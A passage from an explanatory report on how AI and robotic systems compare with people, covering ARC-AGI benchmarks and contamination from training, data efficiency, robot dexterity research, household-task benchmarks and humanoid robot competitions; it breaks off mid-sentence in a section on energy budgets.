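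The foundation took a similar view of the models available in March. It argues in its technical report that they reason well where training gave them enough knowledge of a subject and where a computer can check the answers, while human reasoning is not tied to a subject in this way. The report also describes a case of preparation that the foundation's tests had failed to exclude. While solving an older ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard color code, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. It had evidently learned a lot about ARC in training.

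ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because the private games differ from the public ones. The foundation can keep its games secret, but it cannot inspect what a company trains on, and a developer could train a model on any number of invented games with hidden rules. It is debatable whether that would count as cheating, since people who have played many video games also get better at new ones.

Chen and colleagues' reply that evolution gives a child a head start also applies here. The games require an understanding of objects, space and things with intentions, and infants show signs of this very early. A model starts with random weights and has to learn all of it from data. On this argument, a model's training should be compared with human evolution and childhood together, and a fair test of learning speed starts only once the model is trained and the person has grown up. ARC-AGI-3 is such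 a test, because it gives adults and trained models tasks that are new to both.

Children also take in far more data than the number of words they hear suggests. LeCun has estimated in his talks that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that her eyes send her brain about 2 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 100 trillion bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The estimate weakens Patel's comparison, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data.

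Evolution is an inexact match for training because genes can pass on far less information than a large model's weights can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most about 750 million bytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, holds more than 2,500 times as much. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit on what genes can carry the "genomic bottleneck". Evolution must therefore have supplied something much more compact than a set of solved problems, such as a layout for the brain and good ways of learning, with most of the detail left to experience. Training, by contrast, stores an enormous number of specific facts and methods in the model's weights.

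The comparison with evolution explains why a person needs less data than a model, but it does not show that the two learn equally well. If evolution mainly gave people an efficient way of learning, then people have the ability that critics say the models lack.

Some small systems show that good design can partly make up for a lack of data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version, after a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns.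 It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per puzzle.

Neither result makes huge amounts of training unnecessary. Cognizant's model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and its designers had built the two-dimensional layout of the puzzles into it. Case and Danger also supplied the patterns for their program to look for. Both would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula, although they came from the designers instead of from data. Still, the experiments make it plausible that people learn from so little data because they start with a suitable design. They also show that a machine can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without training on much of the internet.

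For judging what a system can do today, knowing which tasks it adapts to slowly is more useful than knowing why it adapts quickly to others. Long preparation should help less as tasks become less like anything in training. The Witness results suggest this is true of Opus 5, but they cover only one model from July and a small private benchmark. Astra's scores on the private ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that its preparation already covers a wide range of tasks.

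### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, the foundation had said that it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

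The organizers think current models can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and cite the recent proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. Some mathematicians would say that proofs like these already contain new ideas. To show a gap, the new test will need a practical way to distinguish invention from a very thorough search, and it cannot rely on counting moves to a known goal.

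It will also need a new human baseline. Hundreds of ordinary people could show how many moves a game takes in a 90-minute session, but few of them would invent something in that time. If the tasks require real innovation, most people may fail them too, and a model's failure would then be weak evidence about whether it matches an ordinary person. The foundation avoided this problem in its earlier tests by choosing tasks that people find easy.

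## How close robots are to the human hand

Handling objects requires reacting in real time, unlike playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, which doesn't advance until the player moves. A wet glass, for example, keeps slipping while its holder decides what to do. Handling objects also depends on information that a camera often can't supply, because the fingers cover the point of contact.

### The hand as a system

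A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom and about 17,000 touch sensors, according to the blog Second Thoughts. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of these sensors, Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). The sensors come in four main kinds. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and pick out edges and textures, while Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Deeper in the skin, Pacinian corpuscles pick up other vibrations and Ruffini endings respond to stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

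The hand also reacts quickly. In 1984 Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that people tightened their grip about 75 thousandths of a second after an object slipped. That is less than half the time most people need to react to something they see.

Skin repairs itself, so a fingertip can rub against cloth, metal and stone for eighty years. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but Second Thoughts reports that none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

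### What touch adds when someone fastens a button

A woman buttoning her shirt while looking out the window finds the button by its rim and turns it on edge between finger and thumb. With her other hand, she feels for the slit in the cloth and holds it open. As she pushes the button, she feels the cloth resist and then give way, so she knows the rim has gone through. If the button catches, she feels the thread pull and changes the angle.

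A camera above a person's hands as she fastens a button would show mostly her knuckles. Even with a clear view, it could not measure how hard she was pressing, and a button halfway through its hole looks much the same whether it is sliding or stuck. Sight doesn't help when she feels for her keys in a coat pocket. She has to tell a key from a coin by its teeth and weight, then pull it out without bringing a tissue with it.

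Brooks describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden that show what happens without this information. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, researchers have numbed her fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly, drops one match, can't pick it up from the table, and takes four times as long. This is a demonstration with one person, but it fits the common experience of struggling to button a coat with very cold fingers. She did eventually light a match, which shows that sight and patience can partly replace touch.

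### How a model turns images into movements

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, released a vision-language-action model called π0.7 in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes its two main parts, a language model with 4 billion weights and an "action expert" with 860 million. The language model processes recent camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and the action expert uses the result to produce the movements. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the instruction can also specify how fast and how well to do the job, and include a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. A separate world model generates that picture.

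The action expert produces movements in chunks, each a short series of positions for the joints or the gripper. In the π0 family, it starts from random numbers and refines them into one definite movement. This avoids averaging the different movements people made in training. If half of them had moved the arm past a cup on the left and half on the right, the average would go straight through the cup.

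During training, a program takes a correct movement *a* and some random noise *n* and mixes them:

*x* = (1 − *t*) × *n* + *t* × *a*

where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives *x*, *t*, the images and the instruction, and learns to output the difference *a* − *n*. When the robot is working, the network starts from fresh noise and adds a tenth of its output at each of ten passes. Suppose the right movement is 4 cm to the left and the noise happens to be −2. The difference is 6, so each pass adds 0.6, and after ten passes the number is 4. Different starting noise can lead to the left-hand path or the right-hand one, but rarely to the cup.

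In a comparison in *World-to-Wrist* (2026), the original π0 needed 0.42 seconds to compute a chunk of 50 actions, about five times as long as a person takes to tighten their grip on a slipping glass. The delay is partly a design choice, since another model in the comparison computed 7 actions in 0.07 seconds, but even a faster model that has only cameras must see the slip before it can respond. Speed also did not determine which model worked best, since the slowest of the three, which predicts what the robot's wrist camera will see next, succeeded in 70% of real-world trials of fine manipulation, against 42% for π0.

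### Four kinds of training

Robots learn most manual skills starting with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's account of the usual method. An operator moves a copy of the robot's arms, or wears a headset and holds controllers, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. But the operator usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists or touch through its fingers, and does little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson estimates the precision at 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to handle a towel but not a buttonhole.

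The second source is recordings of people using their own hands. Video is cheap and plentiful but doesn't record forces. By April 2026, the robotics company Generalist had collected more than half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices or using handheld grippers. Unlike people filmed with bare hands, they work through the same kind of gripper as the robot and feel its resistance.

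Simulation lets robots practice without wear or breakage. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that, for Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to build thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings of real scenes. The developers combined these trials with real demonstrations.

Finally, a robot can learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. This matters because good operators make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from one. A robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path may reach a position that no recording shows. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist models to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, then trained a single model, π0.7, on recordings of their work. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates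 and sometimes worked faster. Its training data also included poor attempts, labeled as poor, so the model could learn from them without imitating them.

### Why contact and soft objects are difficult

When two fingers hold an object up, friction has to support its weight. If *W* is the weight and *μ* the friction between finger and object, each finger must press with a force of at least

*F* = *W* ÷ (2*μ*)

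To hold a full glass that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 g), each finger must press with 3 newtons when *μ* is 0.5. If the glass is wet and *μ* drops to 0.25, each finger must press with 6 newtons. A camera may show that the glass is wet, but it doesn't measure the friction or the force. A robot without touch can squeeze hard every time, which works for rigid objects such as a metal bracket but damages soft ones such as a ripe peach.

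Small errors in position also matter more after contact. A gripper that stops 1 mm above a table does no harm, but one that aims 1 mm below the surface pushes on it with 20 newtons if the arm and table together give way by 1 mm under that force. Moving faster makes control harder because friction behaves differently and the robot has less time to react.

The shape of cloth is also hard to describe. Holson points out that a wooden block can rest on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. A robot can sometimes get around this by pulling a corner and looking at the result, but this works better for a towel spread on a table than for a placket bunched under the fingers.

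### Brooks's argument

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, thinks companies training humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from huge data sets transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language, but argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image networks preserve which points lie next to each other and look for the same patterns across the whole image, a design that drew on research into the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

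Brooks also thinks the systems may be learning the wrong thing. Robots are usually trained to go directly from the latest sensor readings to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as find the rim, turn the button and push, and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told journalists that the problem was "a few-years-away", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

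The first half of his argument depends on an analogy. Earlier successes used carefully prepared data, so dexterity probably needs it too, though this isn't certain. The second half is easier to test. If touch data are essential, robots without them should fail at manual work however much video they learn from.

### Results since his essay

Brooks had pointed to Holson's "humanoid Olympics", fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced in a post called "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. The company had fine-tuned the model for these tasks, so the result showed more about what training could achieve than about what a robot could do when first asked.

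Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, is the clearest challenge to Brooks on reliability. The company trained the base model only on recordings of humans, then added about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a version without the earlier training averaged 19%. Without human intervention, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, folded more than 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks.

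These runs are long for robot research, but they leave some doubt about the exact success rate. Even if all 86 shirts came out right, a robot that fails 3.4% of the time would manage such a run once in twenty tries. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, against about 34 for earlier models, and could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. Generalist gives no time for an experienced packer using her own hands. The jobs also repeat the same actions with the same kinds of object, and the company says some other tasks fell short of 99%.

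GEN-1 undermines the claim that useful manual skill requires elaborate touch sensing. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's view of video, because the people wearing the devices could feel what they were doing, and this shaped their movements. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports another kind of evidence from Figure, a humanoid company that Brooks criticized by name. Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior. Such data evidently help a great deal, although folding towels and making beds need less fingertip precision than lighting a match.

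π0.7 did better on novelty than on precision. Physical Intelligence had it fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the training data contained no folding. It succeeded 80% of the time, The Decoder reports. Expert operators who had folded shirts by remote control on a smaller robot had about the same success rate when they first tried the heavy arms, and they had an average of 375 hours' experience. So the model matched skilled people here, but people working through a machine they had never used for the job.

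Its best-known demonstration was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some data from another group, so the task was partly new. The model succeeded 5% of the time with no guidance and 95% with step-by-step human instructions, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). It could therefore mostly perform the movements, but without instructions it usually failed to choose the right next one.

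Robots seem to have more trouble with new movements than with scenes that look different. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports the 2025 model's average progress through a task on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions and 0.81 when the scene looked different, but only 0.54 when the task required new actions.

### The same model at different tasks

Academic groups often compare their systems with π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence. *FreshVLA* (2026) used four tabletop tasks, including stacking bowls and collecting toys, with 30 demonstrations for each. *CF-VLA* (2026) tested wiping a table, pouring water and folding a towel into thirds, and *A1* (2026) used other real-world tasks. *Beyond Actions* (2026) covers eleven tasks, five of them two-handed, for dexterous robot hands, and reports 1,650 attempts with its own system.

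| Comparison | Date | Group's own system | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FreshVLA* | November 2026 | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| *CF-VLA* | April 2026 | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| *A1* | April 2026 | 56.7% | 47.5% |
| *Beyond Actions* | October 2026 | 51.0% | 39.2% |

Every group's own system came first, which is unsurprising because the group also chose the tests. In the last column, the same model succeeded between 39% and 77% of the time, depending on the tasks and how each group trained it. Readers can therefore learn little about a robot's dexterity from a single success rate unless they know what the robot had to do.

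The system in *Beyond Actions* succeeded in 62% of one-armed attempts but only 37% of two-handed ones, and it unlocked an iPad in only 7% of attempts. π0.5 did slightly better with one arm but succeeded in less than 10% of two-handed attempts.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind's July model could control a five-fingered hand well enough to tie knots, but not reliably. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own success rates with this hand:

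- unscrewing a light bulb: 92%
- tying a trash bag: 44%
- sealing a ziplock bag: 40%
- screwing in a light bulb: 36%
- using a dustpan: 32%

Screwing in a bulb takes the same fingers and similar twists as unscrewing one, but the robot also has to line up two threads it can't see and notice if they have crossed. Parada acknowledged that the company was still working towards human-level precision and speed.

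Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, moving liquid with a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box. Depending on the task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These improvements are relative, so a 30% gain in tying a trash bag would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, and a 100% gain would raise it to 88%.

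The 96% success rate reported in headlines comes from a different test. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid working on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its one job was kitting, which meant taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placing them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It corrected some of its own mistakes.

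The trial used real parts in a working factory, so it is better evidence than a laboratory video. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the plant. But the figure covers only rigid parts of known kinds, handled in a prepared workplace after training for that job, and does not apply to bows or pipettes. Google DeepMind described the trial as a pilot, and Infobae does not report the number of attempts or a human worker's speed or error rate.

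The account also does not specify whether a success means one bracket or one complete tray. With ten brackets per tray, a 96% success rate per bracket would mean at least one error in about a third of trays. A 96% rate per tray would mean that the robot handled about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. Parada told the same reporters that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs. GEN-1's 99% and π0.7's broader but less reliable skills fit that trade-off.

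### How errors add up over a long task

If a task has *n* steps, each with chance *p* of success, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A robot buttoning a shirt with seven buttons must complete 28 steps if, for each one, it has to find the button, find the hole, push the button through and pull the cloth flat.

| Success per step | Whole shirt, no second tries | Whole shirt, one retry after every failure |
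|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 75% |
| 96% | 32% | 96% |
| 99% | 75% | 99.7% |
| 99.9% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds at 96% of the steps thus fails to finish two out of three shirts. As with LeCun's argument about language models, a system that can correct its mistakes avoids most of these failures. The last column shows the results if the robot notices every failure and its second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first.

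People constantly rely on being able to recover from mistakes. The woman misses buttonholes too, but she feels the miss and tries again without looking down. Robots are getting better at recovering. GEN-1 could put down a badly held washer and pick it up again, or pass it to its other hand. But physical mistakes are often permanent. If a robot succeeds at 96% of steps and gets one retry, but half of its failures can't be undone, such as tearing off a button, it finishes 56% of shirts, rather than the 96% it would finish if it could retry after every failure.

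### How much practice a new skill takes

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers usually teach a robot a new job. They collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One of the company's customers, Almond, spent four days on this cycle teaching its two-armed robot to remove the rough edges from spacers, small parts used in the robot's own assembly. A person would probably need one demonstration and a few minutes of practice.

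The amount of data needed to learn each skill has fallen quickly. FreshVLA needed 30 demonstrations per task, and GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data. Google DeepMind says the smaller version of its July model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August, went further. A person demonstrates a short task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the software puts the recording into the model's 30-second context window. The robot then tries the task without any change to the model's weights. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded 83% of the time.

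This is in-context learning of a physical skill, close to what people do when someone shows them how a latch works. After training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the model also used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it scooped the block up instead. Generalist searched almost 1.9 million scenes in the training data and found nothing closely resembling that use of a dustpan.

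However, all the tasks were short and simple, and the company says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than trained ones. A skill also disappears when its recording leaves the 30-second window. Saving the recording and reloading it would restore one skill at a time, but it would not make the robot more skilled than it was on its first, clumsy attempt.

The small figures also leave out earlier training. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of recordings, equal to about 86 years of one person's waking life. Generalist itself compares fast adaptation to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". A child opening a new kind of latch also draws on experience, but far less of it. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Rao, too, considers robots much less efficient learners than people.

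### Hardware or control

One way to separate the two is to let a person control the machine. Many people who have lost a hand use a split hook, a prosthesis with two metal fingers, and can dress, cook and use tools with it. They get only rough information about force, through the cable and harness that work the hook. The people who recorded data for Generalist also did a great variety of work with a two-fingered gripper in each hand. A simple gripper is therefore good enough for many everyday jobs if something as capable as a human brain controls it.

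Google DeepMind's July and November models both ran on Apollo 2 with the same type of five-fingered hand, which has 22 degrees of freedom, so the improvement between them came largely from better control. Some robot hands have up to 27 degrees of freedom, so the number of joints is no longer the main difference from a human hand.

Remote control can also mislead. An operator may fail to thread a needle with a robot hand because the link between her hand and the robot's is poor, not because of the robot itself. Researchers at MIT have tried to improve that link with a device that Brooks describes. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm away. Her fingers move the robot's, and she feels the forces on its joints. Sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record touch.

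Hardware is the larger obstacle for tasks that depend most on touch. Second Thoughts finds that some robot hands match the human hand in one respect or another, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Brooks wrote that nobody had yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that this may be changing, though a pilot can't show how well a hand will work after five years of shifts.

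To find a key in a pocket, a robot would need better touch sensors and many hours of recorded touch to train on. Few such recordings exist because the sensors that could make them are rare and wear out. Companies have been able to improve control without better hands for tasks like picking up brackets and folding boxes, where cameras capture most of the information the robot needs.

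## Whether one machine can do many physical tasks and keep going

In the Mercedes-Benz trial, a humanoid robot only moved brackets from bins to trays. A person who did that all morning could carry boxes upstairs in the afternoon, go for a swim after work and then cook dinner. To match that person, one machine would have to do equally varied tasks one after another, for hours, without a technician changing its hands or software between them.

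Many summaries of what robots can do don't address whether one machine can do many tasks and keep going. In a 2026 survey, Epoch AI judged each task by whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, a single arm or a platform on wheels. A list made that way could contain a hundred abilities even if each robot had only one of them.

### Ten tasks with one simulated body

In Artificial Analysis's November test, language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks were walking through a warehouse, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, playing a toy piano, making a chess move, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, making pour-over coffee and watering plants. Success was defined exactly. For example, the coffee task required at least 150 ml of water to go through the dripper, with no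 more than 5% spilled.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Most of Astra's successes came from four tasks it completed every time: the warehouse walk, the piano, the abacus and the cart. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Still, the models are improving fast. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for September's GPT-6 Astra.

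Every model was poor at grasping. The nine models got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, Artificial Analysis reports. Whenever a model got the box onto the shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had information that it was fragile, according to Laurente-Ticong.

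The test measured whether a model could do many different tasks, but not whether it could keep going from one to the next, because each scored episode was a fresh run in a new scene. The models also depended on the separate controller that kept the robot upright. In July, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

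An average over many tasks also depends on which tasks the designers chose. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives the example of RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that needed precision. Specialized robot models showed the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks might have put one of them first.

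### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a broader test, with 100 simulated household tasks that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has a wheeled base and two arms with simple grippers. It often has to find things in several rooms and finish a long series of steps. For training, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) supplies 20,000 recordings (200 per task) of people controlling the same robot remotely to do the tasks. The recordings average just under six minutes, and an entrant's robot gets one and a half times as long as people took on average.

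A run is a full success only if the robot meets every condition of the goal. Entrants also get a partial score, Q, for the share of conditions met. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the 2025 winner fully completed 12.4% of its hidden test runs, with an average Q of 0.26. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, which fully completed 41.2% of its hidden test runs, with an average Q of 0.615. This is a large improvement in one year, especially since the organizers had doubled the number of tasks and cut the time allowed.

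Success varies a lot between tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that, on the public version of the test, the robot cooked a brisket in 7 of 10 attempts but never cleaned the patio. On average, it met 70% of the conditions for organizing art supplies, but it finished the job in only 3 of 10 attempts. An employer might accept a robot that usually misses a minor step, such as picking up one paintbrush, but not one that usually misses a dangerous one, such as turning off the oven.

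Unlike a real kitchen, the simulation also pauses while the robot's software computes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's (2026) rules allow an average of one second of computing time per step, and the recordings have 30 steps per second. A system could therefore take half a minute to decide what to do in the next simulated second.

### Whether one program does all hundred

Entrants differ in how much of their system they share between tasks. He et al. trained one model on all 100 tasks, then added small sets of extra weights for groups of similar tasks and for skills such as picking up and opening. Separate software estimates how far the robot has got in a task and switches these extra weights on and off.

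In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) went further in combining skills, using a single set of weights for all 100 tasks. Their team had won in 2025 with four versions of a model, each handling some of that year's 50 tasks. Q on those 50 tasks rose from 0.260 in 2025 to 0.371 in 2026. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that tasks compete for a system's limited capacity, but any loss from such competition here was smaller than the gain from other changes, including much longer training.

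However, that model receives a code for one of the 100 tasks instead of reading instructions, so nobody can give it a new task without more training. A person controlling the same arms could do a new chore as soon as someone described it.

A language model can at least read the request. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot, using tools for looking and moving, on 14 tasks where their own trained model was weak. Astra first had a practice session on other examples of each task. Its average Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained model. They had picked those tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a fair sample. Still, Astra could clearly do jobs that the trained model had not learned from thousands of recordings. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a language model that planned for trained robot policies completed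 37 of 100 runs on five BEHAVIOR tasks, while a single robot model completed 7.

Using Astra this flexibly is slow and expensive. He and colleagues cite another group that tried Astra once on each of the 100 tasks and succeeded in 37%. Preparing for and carrying out a task took over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens on average, while a person using the same robot takes about six minutes. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that, outside simulation, Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement and is far too large to run on a robot's own computer. A robot that relied on it would stop working when the internet connection failed.

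### The Beijing half-marathons

At a public race, spectators see the falls that a company could leave out of its demonstration videos. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, and most of the robots didn't finish. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, more than twice as long as the human winner (Reuters, 2026). It needed three battery changes and followed a man who ran ahead of it with a signaling device on his back.

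More than 100 teams entered robots in the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026. Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026) reports that nearly half of the robots ran without remote control. The winner, built by the phone company Honor, was one of these. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) reports that it finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the men's world record.

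Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that a remote-controlled robot of the same type finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 58 minutes. Without that rule, the autonomous robot would have lost by about 4%. The small gap suggests that finding the way was no longer the hard part on this course, even with its slopes, curves and narrow sections.

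Teams could still change batteries during the race. The Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) describes a judge who followed each robot and recorded battery swaps, but it does not report how many the winner made. The winning robot's time is therefore weak evidence of how far it can run on one charge. The race also tested a single skill for less than an hour.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

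The Games, also in Beijing, cover many more skills. All About Industries reported that at the first Games, in August 2025, a remotely controlled robot won the 1,500 meters in 6 minutes and 34 seconds, while the runner-up and the winner of the 100 meters were autonomous. The Robot Report noted that many viewers commented on the operators steering the runners and boxers with joysticks or tablets. According to a Particle.news summary, *China's World Humanoid Robot Games Close With Chinese Medals and Exposed Limits*, battery swaps, falls and breakdowns were common.

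A year later, the winning time for the 100 meters had dropped from 21.50 seconds to 8.64, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) also reports that several robots, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier at the finish. Some gave off sparks, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. A race this short needs no battery change. AP doesn't say whether the champion steered itself, but a referee told Global Times that more robots were now competing autonomously, especially in the running events.

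The 2026 Games also had 21 events based on real work. In the household event, a robot had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry. Partway through, a voice told it to bring in a parcel, and it then had to resume its work. If a person intervened, the organizers counted the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its weight. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) reports that the hotel event used the same rule and gave each robot 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock a room and make the bed.

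The Chinese company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events with robots that ran autonomously throughout, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Its run in the home event lasted more than 20 minutes, which is good evidence that a robot can keep track of a series of different chores. But the organizers announced the chores in advance, and Galbot's founder, Wang He, warned that robots may succeed less often with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms.

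Conditions were harder outdoors, at a fire station where robots had to identify hazardous materials, close valves and put out a fire. Only three of the 12 teams that competed on the day finished. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. The Tiangong team, from the Beijing center that built the record sprinter, completed one of the three tasks.

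### Winning one event and combining many

The record sprinter and the prizewinning housekeeper were different machines. This is how some of the robots at the 2026 Games divided up the events:

| Robot | Events |
|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, full-size, on legs | 100 meters, 400 meters |
| Tianzhuo, on legs | 1,500 meters, standing high jump |
| "Little Milk Bottle", 80 cm tall, on legs | 100 meters, 400 meters, obstacle race, standing high jump, martial arts |
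| TianYi 2.0, on wheels | events based on real work, including household and hotel jobs |
| Galbot's robots | home, restaurant, retail |

Little Milk Bottle had the widest athletic range in the table, but none of its five events required it to do useful work with its hands. The robots that did the chores were not the ones that ran and jumped. The center that built Tiangong Ultra also makes TianYi 2.0, whose body rises and sinks so that it can reach both a towel rail and the floor. The center entered four robots in about 40 events, all on one software platform. Robots that share a platform don't necessarily share skills, and there is no sign that the program that makes the beds could also control a robot running the 400 meters.

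Machines have long beaten people at single physical tasks. Cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century, and a crane can lift more than any weightlifter. The winning robot sprinter is more impressive than a car because it has to balance on two legs, but Usain Bolt could also stop after the finish line, walk to the changing room and untie his shoes. To compare the range of robots' physical skills with people's, organizers could hold something like a decathlon, in which the same robot, with the same software, runs a race, cleans a hotel room and cooks a meal on the same day. Its results could be mediocre, as most people's would be.

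### An energy budget

Doing all that in a day takes energy. Figure, the humanoid company, gives its third robot a battery of 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a running time of about five hours. Average power is energy divided by time:
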